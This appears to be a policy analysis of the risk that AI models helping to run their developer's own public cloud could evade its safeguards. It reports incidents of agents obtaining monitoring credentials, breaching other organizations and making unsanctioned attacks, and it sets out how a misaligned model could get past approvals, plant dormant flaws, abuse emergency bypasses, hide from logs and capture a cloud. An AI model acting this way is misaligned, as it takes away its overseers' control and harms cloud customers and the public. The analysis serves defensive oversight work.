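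Where a security tool runs may matter more than who owns it. In 2021, the security company Trend Micro described attacks on Alibaba's cloud customers by criminals who wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's rented machines came with a security program installed, and the intruders tried to remove it. A firewall outside the machine is harder for an intruder inside it to switch off. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool, although OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used these credentials to disable anything.

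### Why silence from a cloud owner proves little

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, and Meta confirmed its own to reporters. Kerns reported Google's Gemini test breach. If Microsoft or Amazon had disclosed no similar incident, that would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

A company may not have looked for incidents, as Anthropic had not until July. A company that runs fewer hacking tests, or uses less capable models in them, would also have fewer incidents to find. That could apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's own models, but having fewer incidents for that reason would be weak evidence of what those models might do with authority over a cloud.

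A company may also know about an incident and keep it private. The public heard about the December 2025 disruption at AWS from employees who spoke to the Financial Times, and about Meta's test breach from people who spoke to The Information.

The most important kind of incident here, misuse of the owner's cloud by a model, would be especially easy to miss from outside. In the test breaches, the models attacked other organizations, which could have noticed and complained, as Hugging Face did. If a model misused its owner's cloud without disturbing any customers, there might be no outside victim who knew about it. When OpenAI tried to work out what its agents had done, it could compare its records with Hugging Face's, but an integrated developer might have only its own.

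## Whether the large clouds' internal safeguards would stop a misaligned model

If no second company can stop an integrated developer's model, the developer has to rely on its own safeguards. Google, Microsoft and Amazon built most of theirs against insider risk, the danger that an employee misuses access or that an outsider steals an employee's account. A misaligned model with an engineer's permissions poses much the same problem. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a technical description last updated in 2024, explains that one such safeguard works "regardless of whether the actor has malicious intent", so Google wouldn't need to know a model's aims for the safeguard to restrict it. But safeguards of this kind also depend on employees working at human speed, doing one job at a time, and needing help from colleagues who may refuse.

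### Approval by a second person

At Google, an employee who wants access to a sensitive live system must give a business reason and get another authorized employee's approval. Google applies the strictest version of this rule to "foundational" services, such as its identity and access system. Nobody can get into those alone, even in an emergency, unless the normal tools have locked everyone out.

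Microsoft sets a minimum number of approvers for code changes. In 2024 it introduced a "proof of presence" check, which confirms that a person is present when a change goes in, and has since extended the check to 61,000 code repositories. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems after its Kiro agent disrupted AWS.

A dishonest employee who needs a second person's approval has to fool or recruit a colleague, who may report the attempt. A model can run as many copies, which aren't independent of each other the way colleagues are. If one copy can approve another's request for access, requiring approval adds almost no protection, even though the company has followed its rule. Google's descriptions refer to approval by "personnel" and don't address whether an agent could count as an approver. A company can prevent this problem by accepting approvals only from people. Microsoft's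 presence check helps to enforce that, but it doesn't ensure that the person present has read the change.

A model can also keep submitting harmful changes until one is approved. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly approves 1 harmful change in 100, and each mistake is independent. A model that submitted 200 would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one approved. But each rejected change would give reviewers a chance to become suspicious, unless they mistook the flaw for an ordinary bug.

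### Limits on direct access

Google's engineers once administered machines by logging in and typing commands. Most now have to use a safe proxy, a program that runs only commands on a preset list and requires a second person's approval for risky ones, such as deleting data. An engineer who needs more access can request temporary membership of the group that runs a service, usually for less than a day. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers have no standing privileges on live systems and must request them for a limited time.

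Amazon describes a stricter limit for the Nitro servers that run its virtual machines. It says nobody can log in to the layer beneath the customers' machines, and staff maintain that layer through a small set of logged commands. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

A fixed list of commands restricts a thousand copies of a model as well as it restricts one person, as long as the commands are harmless in any quantity. Restarting one server is routine, but restarting 50,000 at once could cause a major outage. Google explains that safe proxies can therefore limit how fast anyone restarts machines. Time limits on access give less protection because, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed, a fast agent could do far more in the few hours an engineer might need to finish one repair.

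Google's proxies follow a principle called Zero Touch Prod. Under it, automation makes every change to a live system, unless software has checked the change beforehand or staff use an audited emergency route. At a 2019 conference organized by USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers presented the principle as a way to prevent outages. In one of their scenarios, an engineer writes a quick script to restart some servers and delete old data, and a mistake in it affects every machine.

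This principle assumes that automation is more predictable than people. That is reasonable for a fixed program that colleagues have reviewed, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. If Google classed an agent as automation, the agent could make live changes that an engineer could not make by hand. The principle protects against a misaligned agent only if Google makes the agent use the same proxies and approvals as staff.

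### Matching running software to reviewed code

Binary Authorization for Borg links the programs in Google's data centers to reviewed code. First, an engineer other than the author approves a code change. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that records which source code it used. When someone asks Borg, Google's job scheduler, to run the program under a particular service's identity, Borg checks that the program meets the service's rules before issuing the credentials it needs to communicate with other systems. Another process rechecks running jobs at least once a day.

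A model can't get past a cryptographic check by persuasion, so without help it could not run its own unreviewed program under the identity of a protected cloud service. But the check confirms only that a program matches approved code. If a reviewer misses a hidden flaw, the flawed program gets a valid certificate.

The system also has exceptions. During an outage, staff can bypass the check by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason, which alerts Google's central security team. An agent that responds to outages would have legitimate reasons to request a bypass, and a misaligned one might be able to cause the outage first. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser rules, and in rare cases Google turns the check off for them. Machine-learning code under rapid development doesn't always get human review before it runs, though Google says it has other controls to compensate.

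The exception for machine learning could matter most here, because a misaligned model trying to get computing power might pass off unauthorized copies of itself as experiments.

### Gradual release

All three companies release changes in stages. Amazon engineer Clare Liguori described her company's method in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*. A change goes first to a very small part of a service, then to one region, then to larger groups of regions. The company waits between stages, and automatic alarms reverse the change if errors rise.

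Releasing changes gradually works well against mistakes that cause trouble immediately, but a flaw that is triggered only later can still get through. This happened in a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. By Google's account, new code for checking customers' quotas had spread region by region without problems because nothing had yet activated the faulty part. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. Google said afterward that it would spread such data gradually too.

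That flaw was accidental. A misaligned model that planted one deliberately could keep it inactive throughout the release. Longer waits between stages would not reveal it, but staging would still limit a model that tried to change every region's settings at once.

### When one family of models writes, reviews and monitors

Most of these safeguards depend at some point on someone reading a code change, an access request or a log, and companies are giving more of that reading to models. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's source code, identity settings, network layout and live state for weaknesses that would be dangerous in combination. Other agents repair flaws in open-source software, and Microsoft uses AI at every stage of developing new ways to detect attacks.

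Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the multi-agent system's findings, which is good evidence that the system raises few false alarms. That rate doesn't measure how many flaws the system misses. Nobody has counted the missed flaws, and a hidden flaw planted by another model would be among them.

If one family of models writes a change to the control plane, reviews it and monitors the logs, all three jobs could fail together. The models may overlook the same kinds of flaw because they learned from similar data. They may also share a misaligned aim, in which case the reviewer could detect a harmful change and approve it anyway. A shared aim is the worse problem because improving the reviewer's skill would not help.

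To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the writer produces a harmful change 10% of the time, the reviewer passes 10% of harmful changes, and the monitor misses 10% of those that go live. If these failures are independent, 1 change in 1,000 does unnoticed harm. Now suppose half of the harmful changes come from a fault that all three models share, so the reviewer and monitor miss every one. About 50 changes in 1,000 then do unnoticed harm. If the company had tested its reviewer only on ordinary bugs, it would still believe that the reviewer caught 90% of harmful changes.

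No public account shows that any of the three companies has gone this far. Google said in April 2026 that engineers had reviewed its AI-written code. The danger grows as models take over the review too.

### Restoring independence, and what it costs

A company can make a common-cause failure less likely by using different models for different jobs, relying on fixed rules, or leaving approvals to people.

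Microsoft already scans code with more than one model, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). SFI is the Secure Future Initiative, a security program Microsoft began after the 2023 intrusion into its cloud. Using different models reduces blind spots less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

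If copies of Gemini share an aim, a reviewer model from another lab should help more than another copy of Gemini, because it has no obvious reason to protect Gemini's plan. To use one, Google would have to either let a rival's model read its hypervisor code or run an open-weights model on its own machines and accept a weaker reviewer. The extra delay would be small, since a second model can review a change quickly.

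Fixed rules take almost no time to apply, but they also restrict legitimate work. Google sometimes runs untrusted programs in a sandbox, which it reports can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage. Rules also need updating, and at Google a change to a service's Binary Authorization rules is a code change that somebody has to review. If a model could both write and approve that change, the rule would no longer be an independent safeguard.

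Human approval takes the most time. If agents propose 2,000 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to understand each one, the company needs 500 hours of review a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers. Ten times as many changes would need about 625. The company would probably give reviewers less time for each change instead, and approval would become a formality.

Requiring human approval only for changes to the hypervisor, control plane, identity system and the safeguards themselves is much more practical than requiring it for every change. Staff get direct access to Google's foundational services so rarely that a security team checks every case afterward. Agents could still work quickly on everything else, but the company would lose time if an agent found the cause of a control plane outage and nobody was available to approve the repair.

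### The UK test of December 2026

A model that could break through a company's defenses would not need anyone's approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this ability in two OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

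The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

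Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident at OpenAI, failed every time.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and that the network was small and used no cloud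 services, which AISI called unusual for a network today.

The result is therefore weak evidence that these models could break into the control plane of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, but stronger evidence against relying on a well-designed network alone to contain a model. A model that helps to run a cloud would also start with real credentials, which may help it more than the accidental head start did in the test.

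The test had no defenders, so it could not measure whether anyone would have caught the models in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is short enough to fit between two of Google's daily checks on running software. Google also monitors temporary access in real time, which would be more useful against an agent this fast. Cost would hardly limit an attacker, since 100 runs at the median price come to $16,800.

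A model that can break in won't necessarily try to. But in September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other systems depend on, and Google's code checks exist partly to prevent them.

### Separation between research and cloud divisions

If a model in the research division had no path to the cloud's control plane, most of the danger from common ownership would disappear. The published evidence supports some separation between machines, but much less of it concerns separation between divisions.

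Google sorts its programs into four classes by the security they need and runs them on separate pools of machines. Foundational services run on dedicated machines. Programs that could cause widespread outages or that handle customers' data run on production machines. Untrusted code, and any other code that lacks the required checks, can run only on development machines. A research experiment that had skipped code review should be in this group. A model that broke out of it might reach other programs on the development machines, but it would not be on the same machine as the identity system.

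This separates programs by sensitivity, whichever division owns them. It also doesn't restrict a model that Google Cloud's engineers use as a coding agent. Such a model could run on one pool of machines and still change software on another, because its permissions come from the engineer's account. Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, which makes it easier to enforce review everywhere, but a fault in the repository's access rules could affect both research and cloud code.

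Microsoft has created separate accounts and environments for testing and development. It also tries to remove stored credentials that would let someone cross from one environment to another. By July 2026 it reported that 98.7% of these credentials were isolated, up from about 94% in April 2025. The remaining 1.3% may be a bigger problem with models than with people, because many copies of a model could search for them at once. Microsoft also reported that it had met three of its security objectives, nearly completed another three and made significant progress on twelve.

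Neither company's account shows that the people who train its models and the people who run its cloud have separate approvers, access rules and monitoring tools. Amazon provides a narrower example of separation, in that its security agents attack only a test copy of its systems.

### What internal auditors could test

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors at AI developers examine the models, the systems around them, and how managers make decisions. The separation between research and cloud is mainly a matter for the audit of systems, which covers access controls, logging and monitoring. Ordinary computer-security auditors already have many of the skills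 needed to check it, so this depends less on scarce AI specialists than testing the models does.

An auditor could start by listing every account a model can use and tracing which ones can change the hypervisor, control plane or identity system, either directly or by granting themselves new permissions. The auditor could then request cloud access from a research account and check whether the system denies it. To test for common-cause failure, the auditor could submit harmless but realistic flaws and record which ones the human reviewers, the AI reviewers and the monitors each missed. If they all missed the same flaws, the safeguards would be less independent than they looked.

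Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers cover this kind of control. Developers pay specialists to test particular models, and they obtain standard security certificates, but these checks largely don't cover the risks of using a model internally before its release.

Annual audits could also miss new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, which would mean two or three between audits. Microsoft concluded from its own security program that foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Some tests, such as an attempt to reach the control plane from a research account, could run automatically every day.

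Auditors also need to be independent of the models they examine. If Google's auditors used Gemini to search the logs for signs that Gemini had misused its access, they would have the same common-cause problem as the reviewers. They could instead use simple fixed searches, another developer's model or outside specialists. But each outside specialist would need access to some of the company's most sensitive systems, which creates another security risk.

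## How far the harm could spread from one captured cloud

A captured cloud is one whose control plane follows a misaligned model's aims instead of the cloud owner's. It could harm customers by interrupting their services, reading their data, altering their data or software, or using the provider's machines for the model's own ends. A precaution against one of these harms often doesn't protect against another. For example, a hospital that keeps a second copy of its records with another provider can keep working if the first provider fails, but the first provider can still read the records.

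Nobody has reported a model capturing a public cloud. The closest evidence comes from accidental outages and from human spies who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

### Interrupting services

A cloud provider can cut off a single customer. In 2026, Railway, which hosts other companies' software, had a major outage and blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

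The usual protection against wider interruptions is to run copies in more than one region. A region is a group of data centers that should keep working if another region fails. The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how well this works in an accident. It began in Northern Virginia late on October 19 and lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

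DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One automatic program plans which addresses to list, and three others carry out the plans independently. On October 19, one of the three fell far behind. It had checked before the delay that its plan was current, so it wrote what was by then an old plan over a newer one. Another program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region. The automatic system couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

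The outage was mostly confined to Northern Virginia. Even there, machines that were already running stayed up, although customers could not reliably start new ones for most of the outage. Copies of databases in other regions also kept working. But some functions elsewhere depended on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in any region who used AWS's central identity system could not run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service.

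ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, reports that the outage affected millions of users and thousands of companies in more than 60 countries, but does not explain how they were counted.

Regions gave much less protection in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, because Google copied faulty policy data to all of them within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In one of the largest regions, though, so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database they all needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer,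 and the whole incident lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status log.

btw.media's *One policy every region* points out that the failure did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running. Customers mainly lost the ability to make changes. A captured control plane could also order running machines to stop, and a model with authority over every region could do so in all of them.

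A running copy outside the provider's control is therefore better protection than a copy in another region. For example, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that organizations running Microsoft's email software on their own servers were unaffected by Microsoft's email outage of November 2026. But a second running copy is expensive, and it protects a customer only if it can work without the first provider's sign-in system, network addresses and stored passwords.

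### Reading data

Clouds normally encrypt the data they store, but the provider often holds the keys. A customer can instead keep the keys on its own premises, so that the provider stores only data it can't read. This works well for backups but less well for data in use. A program usually has to decrypt data before using it, and an operator who controls the hypervisor could then read the machine's memory.

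Some processors can shield data from the host, a technique called confidential computing. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. It also produces a signed statement of which software started, which the customer can check before sending any secrets but must check with tools the cloud doesn't control. The protection also depends on the chip's design, and researchers have broken several versions of it, in some cases by attaching equipment to the server. A model would need help from someone in the building to attach that equipment.

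The 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion shows how much access one stolen secret can give. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), from a panel of US officials and industry experts, reports that a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

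The spies had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed digital token. The mail servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key could make tokens without signing in. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made business and government mail servers accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the spies access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. They could have read mail from far more than the 22 organizations they chose.

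The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, through an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access. It had that log only because it paid for a premium service. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the intruders were making their own tokens, and when the board reported, the company still didn't know how they had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

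That log came from Microsoft's own systems, which recorded the spies' visits even though the spies could forge tokens. A model that controlled the cloud could leave its own visits out of the logs given to customers, so the precaution that exposed the spies might fail against it.

### Altering data and software

Whoever controlled a captured cloud could change a bank's account balances, replace a program on a customer's machine, or alter the answers of an AI model the customer runs there. There is less evidence about this harm than about the others, because neither 2025 outage involved deliberate tampering and the review board described the 2023 intruders as spies who read and copied mail.

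Customers can limit tampering by signing their software and records with a key kept outside the cloud and checking the signatures somewhere else. They can also keep offline backups, which work best against a sudden, obvious change. If a model altered a few records a week for six months, the later backups would contain the altered records, and the customer would have to work out when the changes began before restoring anything.

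Systems designed to survive failures often handle wrong information badly. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass the account information system if that system failed to respond. In the October 2025 outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass did not start and legitimate customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. That was an accident, but a misaligned model could exploit the same weakness by making a component return plausible false responses, so that no backup took over.

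### Using the provider's machines

A model that controlled the cloud's machines could run more copies of itself, train a successor or attack other networks. A customer's precautions do almost nothing to prevent this, because encryption keys and backups elsewhere protect the customer's own work, not the processors and network connections the model would be using.

Spare capacity limits how much computing power a model could take without anyone noticing. In October 2026, a power failure closed one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the displaced work filled machines in the other two zones and that some customers' attempts to move there failed for lack of capacity. If a model took over a similar share of a region, customers would soon face the same shortages. It could take less from each of many regions, but AI chips are so scarce that taking them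 unnoticed would still be hard.

Outsiders could also see attacks on other networks. They could block traffic from the provider's addresses, but that would cut them off from its legitimate customers too.

### What accidents and intruders can show

Accidents are good evidence of how many organizations depend on a shared component, but poor evidence of how long a deliberate interruption would last, because in an accident the whole staff is trying to restore the service and still controls most of its tools. Even so, AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and Google's status page went down with the rest of its cloud, which delayed the company's first public report by about an hour.

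Microsoft's November 2026 outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A July update had introduced a fault that lay dormant until traffic rose and capacity fell. Servers then began to freeze, and each one's traffic moved to another server with the same fault. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point and that the outage reached 74 countries. Microsoft could not quickly undo a months-old change with its normal methods, so engineers had to write a new update. The company ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes.

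A model trying to prolong an outage could disable the recovery tools or bring the fault back after each repair, so a deliberate attack may last far longer than these durations. But an outage brings hundreds of engineers to examine the system, so a model seeking lasting control would probably read data and borrow machines instead.

The 2023 case is better evidence about a hidden capture, because the intruders had enormous access, used a small part of it, and stayed unnoticed for weeks. A model with spare computing power could read much more mail than human intruders can. The intruders also had no reported ability to change Microsoft's code or lock out its staff. Neither the outages nor the intrusion shows how long a model could hold a cloud against an owner trying to take it back.

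### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one provider holds 30% of the cloud market, and 80% of its customers' workloads (programs together with their data) have no running copy elsewhere. If that provider's cloud were captured, 24% of the market (30% × 80%) could be interrupted at once.

Suppose also that 10% of the provider's workloads use keys it cannot reach, even while the data is in use. The captured cloud could read the other 90%, or 27% of the market (30% × 90%). The two groups can't be added together, because between 21% and 24% of the market would be exposed to both harms.

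| Assumptions (invented, except Amazon's share) | Could interrupt | Could read |
|---|---|---|
| 30% share, 80% with no copy elsewhere, 10% with keys out of reach | 24% | 27% |
| The same, but only 50% with no copy elsewhere | 15% | 27% |
| The same as the first row, but 50% with keys out of reach | 24% | 15% |
| The same as the first row, with Amazon's 26% share of spending | 21% | 23% |

More copies reduce the share of the market a model could interrupt, but not the share whose data it could read. They can even make reading easier, since a model could read the data of a customer who uses two providers by capturing either one. The share it could interrupt would rise if some copies were not independent. For example, if a quarter of the copies in the first row needed the captured provider's sign-in system, a model could interrupt 25.5% of the market.

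Market-share figures like these are only a rough guide to dependence, and they count only direct customers. A shop with no cloud account still can't take card payments if its payment company runs on the captured cloud.

### From harming customers to disempowering everyone else

A model could do enormous damage to a cloud's customers without gaining lasting power over society. To disempower people more widely, it would have to stop governments and other organizations from taking back control, either by staying hidden or by making the consequences of resisting too severe.

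One argument that harm from a captured cloud could spread widely is that many public services and businesses depend on the large providers. Police forces, courts and hospitals reported problems during Microsoft's November outage. Lotz (2026) reports in *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* that Maine's courts warned they might not have received emailed requests for protection orders, and that US government lawyers asked a court for more time. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that Google's London power failure affected HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail.

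Rival labs depend on these companies too. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that the November outage affected some services of Anthropic's Claude. A captured cloud could do much more to a rival lab it hosts, such as copying its weights, slowing its training or shutting off its models when defenders needed them. Security products can fail in the same way. The outage also disrupted Microsoft Defender, which many organizations use to detect attacks, according to Microsoft's final incident report (2026).

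Many of these institutions kept working, however. Baltimore's city services operated normally apart from delayed email, and the UK Supreme Court's online portal still functioned. A Toronto hospital network said the outage did not affect patient care. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Lotz that courts typically have manual back-up plans. This is reassuring about a one-day loss of email, but it is little evidence of how institutions would cope with losing payment systems and medical records for a month.

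Some institutions are also reducing their dependence. After the US government imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the court moved away from Microsoft's software so that a loss of service could not paralyze its work. The court was worried about a government's power over a provider, but the same precaution would help against a captured cloud.

A captured cloud would in turn depend on things its software doesn't fully control, starting with electricity. At the London site, a fault in an underground cable cut off the incoming power on October 20. The batteries could last about five minutes. Two redundant controllers should have signaled the generators to start, but neither did, because both ran the same logic and read the same badly placed sensors, which detected voltage on a disconnected line. The controllers also blocked the staff's attempt to switch the power remotely. The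 staff then moved the site to a standby supply. The whole disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

This case supports both sides. A control system acting on false information overrode the people using it, and a model might cause that deliberately. But people at the site could still change its power source, and somebody who can connect a building to the grid can usually disconnect it. Data centers also need people to deliver generator fuel and replace broken parts. New AI chips come from a few manufacturers, who could refuse to supply a cloud they knew a model had captured. Losing chip supplies would take months or years to matter, but losing electricity could stop a site within hours.

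States can also use force. In March 2026, at the start of a war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones struck AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centers. A cloud with sites in many countries can keep running after losing a few, so several governments might have to act together to stop a captured cloud completely.

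The main difficulty is that turning off a captured cloud also turns off its customers. In the illustrative calculation, governments that cut the power would interrupt the same 24% of the market that the model could. A model could exploit this by threatening to destroy data if anyone moved against it, or by counting on governments to hesitate. The decision to cut the power would be easier if customers had working copies elsewhere, so independent copies limit the model's bargaining power as well as the direct harm.

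If the capture were hidden, governments would not know to respond. The model could read officials' email, learn what investigators suspected and copy itself to other companies' machines. This seems a more plausible route from one cloud to wider power than an open capture. But access to secrets does not by itself give control. Chinese intelligence apparently had access to senior American officials' email for weeks in 2023, and the US government kept making its own decisions. A model would still have to turn what it learned into influence over people, money or weapons, and the outages and intrusions provide no evidence about whether it could.

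The capture of one large cloud could by itself cause an international emergency. Lasting disempowerment would need more, such as a long period without detection, control of several providers, or governments unwilling to accept the consequences of a shutdown.

### The reach of a model inside a renting lab's account

A model with complete control of the account of a lab that rents its cloud would have a narrower reach in most respects. It could interrupt the lab's own products, and such interruptions already matter to many businesses. Haranas counts a series of Claude outages in August 2026 among the ten biggest cloud disruptions of the year. But a customer can often switch to another lab's model in days, whereas moving a bank's databases to another cloud can take months or longer.

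The model could read whatever customers had sent to the lab, such as prompts, documents and code, but not the rest of their data on the underlying cloud. Capturing a lab comes closest to capturing a cloud in the harm the model could do by tampering. By altering the lab's coding agents, it could insert flaws into software at thousands of companies, including the company that runs the cloud.

A lab's account might be as useful as a public cloud to a model trying to run copies of itself, since a large lab rents gigawatts of AI chips to run models. A model trying mainly to get computing power would gain little from the ordinary servers of hospitals and banks.

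The clearest difference is in how many customers lose service when the model is stopped. If a provider suspends a lab's account, as Google did to Railway, it interrupts that lab and the people who use its products, but other tenants can keep running. In a captured cloud, the provider's control plane may not execute a suspension order, and cutting the power instead interrupts every tenant in the building.

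## What company policies and laws require of firms in both roles

No company policy or law appears to require anyone to examine what could happen when an AI developer's model helps to run that developer's public cloud. Company safety policies and AI laws deal mainly with the model. Financial regulators oversee the large clouds under rules that lawmakers wrote with outages and cyberattacks in mind. In a few places, existing rules would let a regulator ask about both the model and the cloud.

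### The cloud owners' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with one, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The frameworks most often cover weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover a model that misuses authority its developer gave it.

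Google has the most specific rules of the three cloud owners. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight so well that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses misalignment risk, including in internal use. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployments". Possible safeguards include limiting what the model can do and monitoring its written reasoning.

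Google decides which internal deployments count as high-risk under the misalignment rules in its Frontier Safety Framework. The rules don't mention cloud customers or authority over infrastructure, even though letting Gemini change Google Cloud's hypervisor would be an obvious candidate. Google commits to fully assessing a new model's dangerous abilities before its first external release but not before its first internal use, although it runs lighter checks on versions in development. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

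Microsoft added loss of control to its list of dangers in February 2026, after the EU, California and New York had adopted rules for frontier models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until it "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". The framework describes what would count as a low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but not for loss of control. Microsoft is still researching how to test for that. It promises to pause development if it can't reduce a risk enough, but without defined levels it is unclear what evidence of loss of control would trigger a pause. The framework has no separate rule for internal use.

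Microsoft mentions its two roles in its framework. Because it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed", it plans to protect its models at every layer, from the data center up. This plan uses the cloud to protect models from theft, but the framework has no plan to protect the cloud from a model.

Microsoft's framework also mainly covers models that Microsoft trains. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it heavily, normally with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft could therefore give Claude authority over part of Azure without an assessment under this framework, though its wider review program might still cover that use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

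Amazon published its framework in February 2025, and that version still appears to be current. A model that crosses one of its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". The framework has no threshold for misalignment, and the promise doesn't cover a model that Amazon uses only internally. An appendix describes two-person rules for sensitive operations and bars engineers from privileged access to services they don't build or run. These limits would restrain an agent that had to follow them, but Amazon wrote them for employees, and its Kiro agent disrupted AWS without a second person's approval.

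### The renting labs' frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic cover internal use more fully. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against the most dangerous abilities even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but calls it "underspecified". OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control. In November 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company described internal deployment as a stage with its own safeguards, under the heading "test alignment, closely monitor behavior" in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

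Anthropic relies more on reports and outside reviewers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires risk reports and sets out how external reviewers examine them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to "request external review of Risk Reports", according to Anthropic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes one outside test, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses.

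| Company | Misalignment | Internal deployment | Models with authority over infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Has a threshold | Reviews high-risk uses first | No specific rule, though they could count as high-risk |
| Microsoft | Tracks loss of control, without risk levels | No separate rule | No rule, though infrastructure is part of how it protects models |
| Amazon | No threshold | Promise covers public release only | Limits on staff access, with no mention of models |
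| OpenAI | Has tiers for loss of control | Separate stage of testing and monitoring | Can control only its own systems |
| Anthropic | Risk reports, with outside review | Outsider has tested its monitoring of agents | Can control only its own systems |

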